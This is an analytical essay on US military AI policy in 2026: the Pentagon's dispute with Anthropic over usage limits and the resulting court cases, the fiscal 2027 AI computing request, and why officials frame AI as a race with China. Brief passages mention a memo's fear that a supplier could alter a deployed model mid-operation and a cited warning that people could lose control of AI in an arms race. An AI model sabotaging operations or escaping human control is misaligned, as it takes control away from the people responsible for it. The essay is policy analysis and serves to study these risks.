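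The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how the dispute began. Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic, but the government did not contest the main events in her account.

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for top secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in 2025 CDAO made it one of four frontier AI suppliers. By January 2026, the company's terms allowed military users to analyze foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. The terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not enforce these limits through the software or directly see what the Pentagon was using Claude for.

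In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spent three months exchanging emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the undersecretary who oversees CDAO.

Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI made kinds of surveillance possible that existing law had not anticipated. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

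Neither argument had much to do with China. They did not fit the shared-threat framing either, because Amodei was not asking for limits that other countries would also accept. In an essay that January, he had called for "bright red lines" against AI abuses within democracies. The dispute is therefore better evidence of how the Pentagon treats a supplier that sets conditions than of how it would treat a proposal to limit AI jointly with China.

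### An ultimatum with two threats

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he said, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defense, to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

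The two threats contradict each other, because one implies that Claude is too dangerous for the military to use and the other implies that the military cannot do without it.

Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company". In a post, Hegseth then accused it of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and barred anyone who did business with the military from doing business with Anthropic. Both men were angry about who commands the armed forces, and neither mentioned China.

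Hegseth made the designation formal on March 3, under two laws. Congress passed the older one in 2010 to address the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage military computer systems. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions for it referred to foreign intelligence, terrorists and "other hostile elements". A group of former officials, including former CIA director Michael Hayden, protested that such a label was meant for companies "beholden to Beijing or Moscow", according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

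Michael had given the reasons in a four-page memo the day before. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behavior during a military operation, that it had asked for a role in approving operations, and that it was growing hostile in the press. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation abroad. Anthropic gave the court press reports linking this to the January capture of Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei had already told the Pentagon that the company did not object.

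Some of this was unconvincing. The government offered no evidence against Anthropic's statement that it cannot reach, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The morning after Hegseth's formal decision, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." Michael would probably not have been about to sign if he had feared sabotage. He and Hegseth more likely wanted to make the company accept their terms.

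They still had a serious point, because a military that relies on Claude has to trust Anthropic's decisions about how future versions will behave. An installed model doesn't change, but it soon becomes outdated, and Anthropic trains the next one. Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, that such a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". The same would be true of any frontier AI company, though, including those the Pentagon chose instead.

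### Removing Claude while using Mythos

The removal went slowly. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, ordered it on March 6 and gave the department 180 days. On April 2 she issued a nearly identical memo that restarted the 180-day period and moved the deadline to September 29. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026), the main difference was that the April version no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk". Hegseth had banned all business with Anthropic, but by then the Pentagon had narrowed the ban to cover only work on defense contracts.

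The Air Force issued its own order on May 21, seven weeks after the second memo. On July 9 its research laboratory wrote to contractors, requiring them to look for Anthropic products anywhere in their systems, report what they found by August 1 and remove everything by September 1. This was hard because software companies build on one another's products, and a contractor may not know that a program it has bought depends on Claude.

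Within a month, the contractors heard that they could ignore the instructions for now, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), which appears to reprint a New York Times report. The reason for the reversal is unclear, but it cannot have been Lin's final ruling, which came on August 27, after the article appeared.

One likely influence was a new Anthropic model called Mythos, which the company announced on April 7 along with a project to use it for cyber defense. Mythos was very good at finding flaws in software, which is useful both for repairing systems and for breaking into them. On April 17, Amodei discussed possible collaboration with senior White House officials. Around the same time, news reports indicated that the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying the model even though the department was removing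 Anthropic's products.

Senior NSA officials argued that without Mythos it would be much harder to find and repair weaknesses in the Pentagon's systems. The government was also testing whether the model could break into well-protected foreign networks. A senior official who had recently left government said that shutting off Mythos would have been "unilateral disarmament", according to ChinaTechNews. The NSA could keep using Anthropic's products despite the ban.

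Pentagon officials denied that the dispute had set them back much. One said the department had installed a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. In May the Pentagon had signed agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*. If those models were about as good as Claude for most purposes, Hegseth could hold firm with little harm to the department's work.

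Mythos both attracted and alarmed officials. In August the administration told the largest AI companies that it would review new models. It wanted to make sure that nobody could use them to make biological weapons or to break into classified systems or the networks that control nuclear weapons. Other countries have reason to fear most of these things too. But the review did not cover open models, which users can modify and many of which are Chinese. An executive whose company had heard the plan said the exemption made no sense because open models can be just as dangerous. A purely American review can do little about Chinese open models, which is one of the stronger practical arguments for talking to China.

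### Two rulings on two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. In San Francisco, Lin provisionally ruled for the company on March 26. In April, the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the designation during the war with Iran. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in how the military obtains vital AI, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

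The final rulings also went in opposite directions. On August 27, Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. Lin also found that Anthropic did not meet the 2010 law's definition of a supply chain risk. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, so its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. The ruling struck down the designation under that law. It also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Lin noted that the Pentagon was free to buy its AI from another company.

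On September 25 the D.C. Circuit voted 2–1 to uphold the designation under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that this law covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product so that it stops working as intended. The majority accepted that Anthropic had good intentions but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older law, because the 2018 law is broader.

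The two courts disagreed about the government's motive. Lin thought officials were punishing speech, while Katsas thought they had excluded the company for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential. Both could be partly right, since Lin was also judging Trump's and Hegseth's posts, and the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only one formal exclusion.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Because the law lists "manipulate" with verbs such as "sabotage", she thought it must mean something deliberate and deceptive, not openly enforcing limits in a contract. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

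For now, the Pentagon and its contractors can keep Claude out of the department's systems, but other agencies are not required to exclude it. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reported the company's argument that the decision leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The September 29 deadline for removing Anthropic's products has passed, but it is unclear how much of the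 work contractors have done.

### Competition as an argument for both sides

Everyone in this dispute wanted the government to have frontier AI. Hegseth wanted it without conditions, NSA officials wanted the best model for their work, and Anthropic wanted to keep supplying it for all but two uses. Hegseth's staff and the NSA both had a stake in frontier AI but were not on the same side, so that stake alone was not enough to determine an official's position.

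They probably disagreed because they needed different things from the technology. Other companies' models could replace Claude for office work and, with some delay, for planning strikes. NSA officials seem to have thought nothing else they had could match Mythos at finding flaws in software. They would have had the same reason to defend Mythos if China had been years behind.

Both sides could appeal to competition. In NSPM-11, Trump promised an advantage over all adversaries and sought to secure it with a supply chain "that cannot be severed in times of conflict". By that reasoning, a supplier that sets conditions looks like a weak point, and the government should discipline or replace it. The former official who spoke of disarmament also argued from competition, but concluded that the United States needed to keep Mythos. Horowitz likewise asked how the country would benefit from losing the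 talent and technology of one of the world's leading AI companies.

The argument about a race with China can be used to support either side, so it is a poor guide to what an agency will do. It may also have mattered less than the officials' other reasons. Trump and Hegseth did not mention a race in February, when they were most determined to punish Anthropic, and the NSA had practical uses for Mythos that did not depend on the argument.

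The two memoranda are still strong evidence for the claim's third prediction, that officials extend the rivalry framing to frontier AI. Biden did so in 2024, and Trump did so more forcefully in 2026. The memoranda are weaker evidence about who was responsible, because they were presidential orders and the agencies' role in drafting them is not public.

The dispute also makes the fourth prediction, less attention to shared dangers, somewhat more plausible, though for a different reason from the one the claim gives. A company that thinks its model is unsafe for some military purpose now knows that it could lose the Pentagon's business, and perhaps that of other contractors, if it writes this into a contract. Some companies will not raise the matter, even when China's military would also have reason to worry about the danger.

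## The fiscal 2027 request for military AI computing

The Pentagon had already asked Congress to fund secure AI computing when President Trump ordered a plan for it in June 2026. Its fiscal 2027 request, published in April, included $46 billion for AI data centers, processors and their operating costs. That was more than three times what it had sought for AI and autonomous systems together a year earlier.

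Large AI models need this kind of hardware, so the request tests the claim better than the budgets for Maven or drones do. If officials can win money for frontier AI by calling it a race, they should be able to do it here.

### Figures that do not match

The Pentagon's public figures for AI do not use a consistent definition. The earliest figures in the table are for a single office, and the later totals include different things from year to year.

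| Fiscal year | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $70 million | Joint AI Center only; a request to shift money from other accounts |
| 2020 | $242 million | Joint AI Center only; its budget |
| 2021 | $0.8 billion | Developing AI; another $1.7 billion for autonomy |
| 2024 | $1.8 billion | AI |
| 2026 | $13.4 billion | Autonomy and AI together, with $200 million specifically for AI and automation |
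| 2027 | $58.5 billion | AI and joint command and control; another $54.0 billion for autonomy |

The drop in the table from $1.8 billion in 2024 to $200 million in 2026 almost certainly does not reflect a real cut in the Pentagon's request for AI. Officials probably counted most of the AI in the 2026 request under the aircraft, vehicles and ships that would carry it.

The size of the 2027 increase depends just as much on the definition. The $58.5 billion is more than four times the $13.4 billion for 2026, but only the 2026 figure includes autonomy. With autonomy added, the 2027 total is $112.5 billion, more than eight times the 2026 figure. At least $85 billion of that total was one-time money that needed a new law. Without it, at most about $27 billion remains, roughly twice the 2026 figure, which may also include some one-time money.

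Many programs could go under more than one heading. House appropriators, for example, put $977 million in their 2027 bill for the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, an uncrewed jet meant to fly alongside fighters. An official could reasonably count it as AI, autonomy or aviation. Secrecy is another problem. The 2027 request includes $2.4 billion for "AI-Enabled Deterrence", and officials say only that it will "accelerate disruptive capabilities".

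The department also has trouble counting its AI work. It had about 600 AI projects in 2018 and reported 378 uses of AI to auditors in 2026. Its AI work is unlikely to have shrunk by a third, so the two counts must have measured different things. In November 2026 the Pentagon failed its ninth audit, according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). That audit covers the department's accounts in general and doesn't show that the AI totals are wrong, but it is a reason not to treat them as precise.

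Budget requests for AI have clearly grown a great deal since 2018, but any exact growth rate partly reflects changes in bookkeeping.

### Four figures for one request

Reports on the 2027 request mention $4.2 billion, $29.5 billion, $46 billion and $58.5 billion. All four figures are correct, but adding them would count much of the money two or three times. The line-by-line list attached to the Department of War's *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) breaks down the $46 billion, and the department's Overview Book gives the $58.5 billion total.

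| Amount | What it is for | Part of |
|---|---|---|
| $58.5 billion | AI and joint command and control | The whole 2027 request |
| $46.0 billion | Sovereign AI Infrastructure | The $58.5 billion |
| $29.5 billion | Equipment, under the Office of the Secretary of Defense | The $46.0 billion |
| $12.3 billion | Operations, under the Defense Information Systems Agency | The $46.0 billion |
| $4.2 billion | Equipment, under the same agency | The $46.0 billion |

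The rest of the $58.5 billion includes $6.8 billion for putting AI into military systems and office work, $2.3 billion for Maven and a related network, and $2.2 billion for research. Officials do not itemize the remaining $1.2 billion or so in their summary. In one chapter they describe the full $58.5 billion as money for AI and command and control, and in another as a "historic" investment in AI.

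DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* reported the $29.5 billion as the cost of an "AI Arsenal initiative". The Pentagon would build hardened data centers, secure enough for highly classified work, at several sites and equip them with supercomputers and GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that run most large AI models). The amount matches the equipment line under the Office of the Secretary of Defense, so it is presumably the same money. In the Overview Book, though, officials use "AI Arsenal" for the whole $46 billion.

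The comptroller's list has a National Security Investment Fund as a $1 billion request under aid to the defense industry, separate from the AI Arsenal request. The same article says that the AI Arsenal money would also let the Pentagon set up this fund. Officials put both requests in one budget line, "Major Equipment, OSD", which may explain the confusion.

Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* mistakes the smallest of the program's three budget lines, only 9 percent of the total, for the cost of the whole program. More importantly, the article points out that this line had no money in fiscal 2025 or 2026 and has no annual money in the 2027 request. All three lines consist entirely of one-time money.

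"Sovereign" suggests computers that the government owns, and most of the plan seems to fit that description. Officials want a central site for training models, regional centers near the combatant commands, and small containerized computing units for the field. They would also pay for some facilities that contractors own and operate, and they want commercial computing available for periods of high demand. Even if the Pentagon owned the machines, it would still depend on AI companies. Its dispute with Anthropic showed that it also needs models, and it still gets the best ones from a handful of developers.

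### An arms race with no named opponent

In the mandatory overview, officials justified the $46 billion mainly by arguing that buying processors piecemeal is wasteful. They did not mention China or frontier models in that paragraph.

The Department of War was blunter in the Overview Book, where it wrote that the United States was replacing scattered projects with a single approach "to win the AI arms race". It said the computers would give the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies a "permanent strategic advantage". On the previous page, officials promised the whole department access to the newest models from "the top American frontier AI labs" and included the cost of deploying them in the $58.5 billion. They still did not mention China in either passage.

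The White House was no more specific in the Office of Management and Budget's *Budget of the U.S. Government*, where it promised to keep American "dominance" in AI and to build new AI infrastructure but did not name a rival. The Pentagon listed the computing under rebuilding the military, and its separate list of spending to deter China includes no AI computing.

The administration wanted a stable relationship with China in 2026, which may explain the omission. Most people in Congress probably assumed the race was with China anyway. Defence Blog named China when it compared the request with Chinese investment in military AI. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, also named China when he argued for new government data centers before a House subcommittee in May.

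The phrase "arms race" matters because Jack Shanahan and Craig Martell, who had led the Pentagon's AI offices, both objected to it. By 2026 officials could use it in a budget book without explaining or defending it. This is good evidence for the claim's third prediction, that officials apply the rivalry framing to frontier AI. But this evidence is only one sentence, and the case for sharing computers instead of buying them separately is just as strong without it.

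The people who run these data centers would also have a more direct stake in frontier AI than Maven's managers or the officials buying drones. If the United States and China agreed to limit the training of very large models, a central training site might lose part of its purpose. It is hard to say how much, because the Pentagon would also use the machines to run existing models.

Officials did promise to test AI tools. They wanted to measure how well models perform, replace the weak ones, and check new autonomous systems so they could deliver them sooner. They did not mention accidents that might harm other countries or limits that rivals might share. A budget book is an unlikely place to discuss either, so the omission only weakly supports the fourth prediction, that shared dangers would get less attention.

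### Waiting for a reconciliation bill

The administration sought the whole $46 billion as part of the $350 billion it wanted from a reconciliation bill. Officials said in a footnote to the Overview Book that they assumed Congress would pass one. Reconciliation had worked in 2025, and it let them ask for AI computing without taking money from ships or salaries in the annual budget.

Senior Republicans began to doubt the plan within two months. *'Not an option'* (Insinna, 2026) reported that Mitch McConnell, who chairs the Senate defense appropriations subcommittee, and Susan Collins, who chairs the full committee, thought another reconciliation bill with defense money was unlikely. Later in June, House Republican appropriators called the administration's approach "risky and uncoordinated", according to Raw Story's *House GOP blasts Trump's 'risky' military funding strategy as Pentagon crisis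 deepens* (2026).

In July, House Republicans proposed a much smaller package of $95 billion, including $73 billion for defense and intelligence, according to Yaffee (2026) in *Mike Rogers supports reconciliation package to fund the military*. The $60 billion in that month's House budget resolution was for defense and presumably left out intelligence. Even if Congress had passed the package, AI computing alone would have used up almost two-thirds of the $73 billion. Some Republican senators objected that the package was too small, according to Sivak and Touchberry (2026) in *Senate GOP skeptical of House's defense bill push*.

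In November, Mike Rogers, the Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said that a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen". He thought that if Congress passed anything, it would have to be a smaller bill to cover the shortfall that operations in Venezuela and Iran had left in the defense budget. Such a bill would leave little or nothing for data centers.

### The Senate's case for annual money

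The Senate Appropriations Committee objected that same month in the statement accompanying its 2027 defense bill. It argued that progress in munitions, drones, missile defense and shipbuilding depends on steady increases in funding, and that "none will be achieved by one-time infusions of cash alone." A company will not build a new factory if the orders may stop after a year. The committee called the administration's request for $43.4 billion in one-time money to start multiyear munitions contracts "at best, a contradiction in terms."

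The argument applies only in part to AI computing. Building a data center is a one-time job, like repairing a barracks. But its processors soon become outdated, and electricity and staff are yearly expenses. More than a quarter of the $46 billion was for operations, and a reconciliation bill would not have covered those costs once the money ran out.

Senate appropriators moved nearly $69 billion of the one-time request into their annual bill. The committee's summary lets readers compare how the main items fared.

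| Item | One-time request | Annual money from Senate appropriators | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiyear munitions contracts | $43.4 billion | $40.6 billion | 94% |
| Golden Dome (missile defense) | $17.5 billion | $9.4 billion | 54% |
| Drones and defenses against them | $53.6 billion | $5.0 billion | 9% |
| AI computing | $46.0 billion | At most about $13 billion | At most 29% |

The last row is a ceiling, not an amount the committee has offered. Munitions, Golden Dome and another $5.7 billion for F-35 fighters account for almost $56 billion of the money that moved. About $13 billion is left for everything else. Drones probably took some of that, and AI computing may have received nothing.

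Even Golden Dome, one of the President's favorite projects, lost almost half of its one-time request. The committee warned that relying on reconciliation "threatens" the program's success, according to *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* (Lawrence, 2026).

House appropriators did not take up the $46 billion. They wrote their June bill to match the annual request and left the $350 billion to reconciliation (Insinna, 2026, *House appropriators release $1 trillion defense bill for FY27*).

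To add AI computing, the Senate committee would have had to cut something else. Its bill totals $1,072.7 billion, about $25 million less than the administration requested for the same accounts. The bill also adds $92 billion to the annual request in areas the committee considers critical, so the committee presumably took a similar amount from other programs. Munitions had obvious advantages over AI computing, since the year's military operations had shown how low American stocks were and companies already had production lines to expand.

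This counts somewhat against the claim's second prediction, that funding rises with the framing. Officials described AI as an arms race, but appropriators of the President's party spent most of their available money on missiles. However, the same appropriators opened their statement by naming China first among the country's adversaries. They were worried about China, but evidently thought missiles would counter it better than data centers would. They might also have funded a much smaller computing program if the Pentagon had put one in the annual budget.

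### Where the bills stand

Congress had not passed a full-year defense bill by late November. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), is dated November 15, more than six weeks into the fiscal year. The final bill will probably need Democratic votes in the Senate. Betty McCollum, the top Democrat on the House defense appropriations subcommittee, has called the defense total an "unprecedented sum" that comes at the expense of education and other needs.

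The stopgap funding that runs through December 11 does little for AI computing because it continues the previous year's funding, and the one budget line created for Sovereign AI Infrastructure had none. The Pentagon can still buy computers from its other accounts, as it did before, but officials wanted to end that piecemeal buying.

### People who expect the money

In the request, senior officials publicly asked for a very large sum for AI computing and defended it partly as a race. The request doesn't show how they rank AI computing against other needs, because they put it in a separate $350 billion package, where adding data centers didn't require them to give up a ship or a pay raise. Leaving it out of the annual budget isn't evidence of a low priority either, since they did the same with munitions, which they called one of their top priorities.

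A budget request can also create supporters for a program before any money arrives. This one lists $16.5 billion of planned work under the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the Pentagon's networks. The intelligence agencies expect to share the machines. Companies that sell chips, build data centers or rent out computing know what the Pentagon wants to buy, and DefenseScoop told its readers to expect "potentially substantial" opportunities. All of them have reason to keep arguing for the program if Congress leaves it out this year.

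They don't all want the same thing, though. Adam Lackey, whose company sells planning software to the military, complained that the emergency request of June 2026 had no line for AI software. Emergency requests are mainly for urgent costs, such as those of a war, but his complaint reflects a real division. A command that needs software gains little from a data center that may open in three years, and software suppliers will compete with data center builders for the same defense dollars. Both can say that the country needs their product to stay ahead.

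The fiscal 2028 request, due in early 2027, will be more informative. If officials put AI computing in the annual budget, they will have to give up something else to pay for it.

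## Other explanations for the rivalry framing, and evidence against the claim

The agencies and companies that hope to build and use the Pentagon's data centers have a reason to call AI a race, but officials might have called it one anyway. They may have been right about China, or they may have repeated what Congress and the White House were already saying or what AI companies had told everyone in Washington. For any of these reasons, offices with no stake in the data centers could have produced much the same speeches and budget documents.

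### China's military is buying AI

The Pentagon has sent Congress a report on China's military almost every year since 2000. According to recent reports, China's military hopes to win by paralyzing its opponent. It would use AI to find weak points in the opponent's networks, sensors and command posts, and then strike them.

For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined more than 9,000 unclassified requests for bids that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. They picked out the AI-related requests with keyword searches and a language model, then read a large share of them. The Chinese military wanted software to detect American ships and submarines, counter American satellites, help choose targets and produce deepfakes. One request was for a system to control more than 80 airborne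 machines at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

Most of the requests were for small sums and had deadlines of three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, counted 2,857 contract awards over the same two years. The 2,090 with a listed price totaled $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each. The U.S. Army's 2024 Maven contract with Palantir alone had a ceiling of $480 million. This comparison understates China's effort, because a ceiling isn't spending and the Chinese total leaves out every classified contract. The number of awards also grew by about 20 percent between the last eight months of 2023 and the same months of 2024. (The study gives 16 percent, but its counts of 1,039 and 1,249 work out to 20.) The public evidence suggests that China's military is experimenting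 widely but hasn't pulled ahead.

The awards also bear on Robert Work's 2018 argument that Chinese companies would share their technology with the armed forces. State-owned companies and research institutes with defense ties made up eleven of the top fifteen suppliers. But almost three-quarters of the 338 suppliers that won more than one contract reported no state ownership. An earlier CSET study of 273 suppliers also found that most were private companies founded after 2010. Work was right that commercial firms would take part, although McFaul and colleagues could not tell whether government policy was the reason.

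Some of this demand is for large language models. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, published a report in October 2025 on the Chinese military's use of DeepSeek's models. According to the Taipei Times (2025), Reuters could not verify all the tenders behind the report but found that organizations linked to the military wanted and used Huawei's AI chips.

So officials had good grounds for saying that China's military was serious about AI. These documents date from 2023 onward, though, so they are weaker support for what officials said in 2017 and 2018. They also don't settle how the United States should respond. Probasco and colleagues studied the threat that worried the Pentagon, and they want the United States both to get better at deceiving Chinese sensors and to talk to China about how the two militaries use decision software, to reduce the risk of escalation. CSET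 is also a participant in the debate. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, sat on the National Security Commission on AI, and CSET's *The National Security Case for Limiting China’s Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (2026) uses the procurement documents to argue for restrictions.

The evidence that China is racing for frontier AI is weaker. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, China's main national AI plan does not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. In the five-year plan of March 2026, officials promised only to explore ways of developing it, and the government has not pooled the country's computing power for a national project. However, the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. An American official could also reply that a military has to plan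 for what a rival could do, whatever its published plans. That is reasonable, but it is a better reason to watch Chinese companies closely than to assume that China's government is in a race.

### Congress and the White House

An office chief who repeats the President's language may just be doing the job. The boldest proposal of 2024 for a race to AGI came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes the commission's call for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. At the time, the Pentagon's CDAO was planning to spend $100 million over two years trying out generative AI.

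President Biden's advisers thought in similar terms. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation with senior officials came back to China. In July 2025, President Trump's AI Action Plan opened by declaring that the United States was in a race for global dominance. *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, describes this as treating AI as a contest with "a single finish line and a single victor". Hegseth's strategy for military AI, published in January 2026, quoted Trump's policy.

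The best evidence for this explanation is that officials quickly changed their language when the people in charge changed. The intelligence agencies rewrote their threat assessments in 2025, though they needed AI money as much as before. In 2026, when Trump wanted a stable relationship with China, Pentagon officials asked for $46 billion for AI computing without naming China in their justification.

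The White House did not always act as if it believed it was in a race with China. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) reports that in the summer of 2025 the administration decided to let Nvidia resume selling certain AI chips to China, which annoyed national security experts in Washington. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, explained that winning meant having the world run on American technology. A government that thought the first country to build AGI would dominate the others would probably not have allowed the sales.

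This explanation works less well for the early years. In February 2019 the Pentagon named China in its AI strategy, which Trump had not done in his executive order the day before. Congress took many of its ideas from a commission whose vice chair had been Deputy Secretary of Defense. Presidents also learn much of what they know about Chinese AI from the intelligence agencies. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a review of academic and policy writing, traces the idea largely to "state actors and policy pundits". That points toward government, but "state actors" includes the Pentagon as well as the White House.

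### The companies' sales pitch

In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up, according to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer. This was years before any Pentagon office worked with frontier models. Judging by timing alone, the companies were probably the first to apply the rivalry framing to frontier AI.

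One intelligence official later concluded that the story was "just being used as a sales pitch". This counts against the claim about budgets, because intelligence officials had as much reason as anyone to welcome a threat that would justify more spending, yet this one did not believe the story.

OpenAI and Google both submitted comments as the White House prepared its AI Action Plan in early 2025. OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Google wrote of a "global AI competition" that policy decisions would settle, as quoted in Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). According to Transformer, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every proposal, including one to loosen copyright rules for training data. The copyright proposal probably did not start from a concern about national security.

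Defense contractors used the same argument to seek larger military budgets. Alexandr Wang told a House Armed Services subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. He was then chief executive of Scale AI, which prepares data for training models and had a Pentagon deal worth $249 million. Transformer also points out that the Pentagon's AI budget request more than doubled between fiscal 2021 and 2024, but this is weak evidence that lobbying worked, because officials have not counted AI consistently from year to year.

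The 2025 comments cannot have given the White House the idea of a race, because Trump had already ordered the plan that January to strengthen American "dominance" in AI. The companies framed their comments to match that goal. They also disagree about export policy. Anthropic has cited competition with China in calling for tighter limits on chip exports, while Nvidia has argued that America wins by selling its technology abroad. In 2018, it was the Pentagon's allies who admonished Google about China.

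Invoking China does not seem to guarantee money for AI. Congress never came near the $32 billion a year for AI research that the commission on AI had asked for, and Replicator, whose founder named China at once, sought only a few hundred million dollars a year. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, told Transformer of an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." The spending record fits better with the view of a speaker named Edelman in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race*, who doubted that competition drives most American policy and thought that people overrate it because it is simple.

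Government and industry are hard to separate completely because people move between them. Michael Kratsios was the Pentagon's acting head of research and engineering in 2020, then a managing director at Scale AI, and is now the President's science adviser. If he calls AI a race, any of the three jobs could explain why.

### What researchers have studied

Researchers have written a lot about the AI race, but little about defense offices. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) come closest to measuring how governments frame AI. They collected official policy texts from 2023 to 2025, including the EU's AI Act, Biden's 2023 executive order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative, to study how each government turns a general fear of AI into something its officials can regulate.

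Their program moved a window of 15 words through the texts and recorded which terms appeared in it together. For any two terms x and y, it then calculated a score called normalized pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(x, y) = log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))] / −log₂ P(x, y)

Here P(x) is the share of windows that contain x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. A score of 0 means the terms appear together as often as expected by chance, and 1 means they always appear together.

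| Texts | Term | Closest neighbor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Safety | Health | 0.52 |
| United States | Safety | Robustness | 0.38 |
| China | *Anquan* (safety or security) | Stability | 0.24 |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same word to mean different things. European officials mean a product that passes inspection, American officials a system that works reliably, and Chinese officials a stable society. Guo and Zhang think these differences explain the mismatch between national rules better than rivalry does. If they are right, the shared-threat framing would be hard to sustain even without a Pentagon constituency, because governments would not agree on what the threat was.

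The American result seems to depend on a single mention of "robustness", though. A word that occurs once in a text falls into 15 successive windows, and "robustness" appears in exactly 15. The study also names no defense document in its American collection, and none of the 49 American terms it lists is "China", "military" or "adversary", so it cannot show how the Pentagon frames AI.

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, accepts for the sake of argument that countries are competing and asks whether abandoning regulation would help them win. That would require a lead to last, rules to slow innovation, and speed to be worth more to national security than safeguards, and Abiri rejects all three assumptions. The performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, and unregulated models could also help other countries' enemies,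 for example to make biological weapons. The argument that rules need not slow innovation is weaker, because much of the research behind it concerns environmental regulation. Abiri thinks the race framing persists because it suits companies, politicians and a public inclined to see competition everywhere, but does not include defense offices among them.

Rendall and colleagues also assume that a race is possible, and they warn that the United States could lose it, that it could start a war, or that people could lose control of the AI. Even if neither country were close to success, leaders who feared that a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage might attack first or hand more decisions to machines to save time. They do not think China is bent on building superintelligence yet, and they want the United States to work on safety both alone and with others. They argue from theory and the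 history of arms races, without studying particular offices. Their work suggests how much harm a false rivalry framing could do, but not who is responsible for it.

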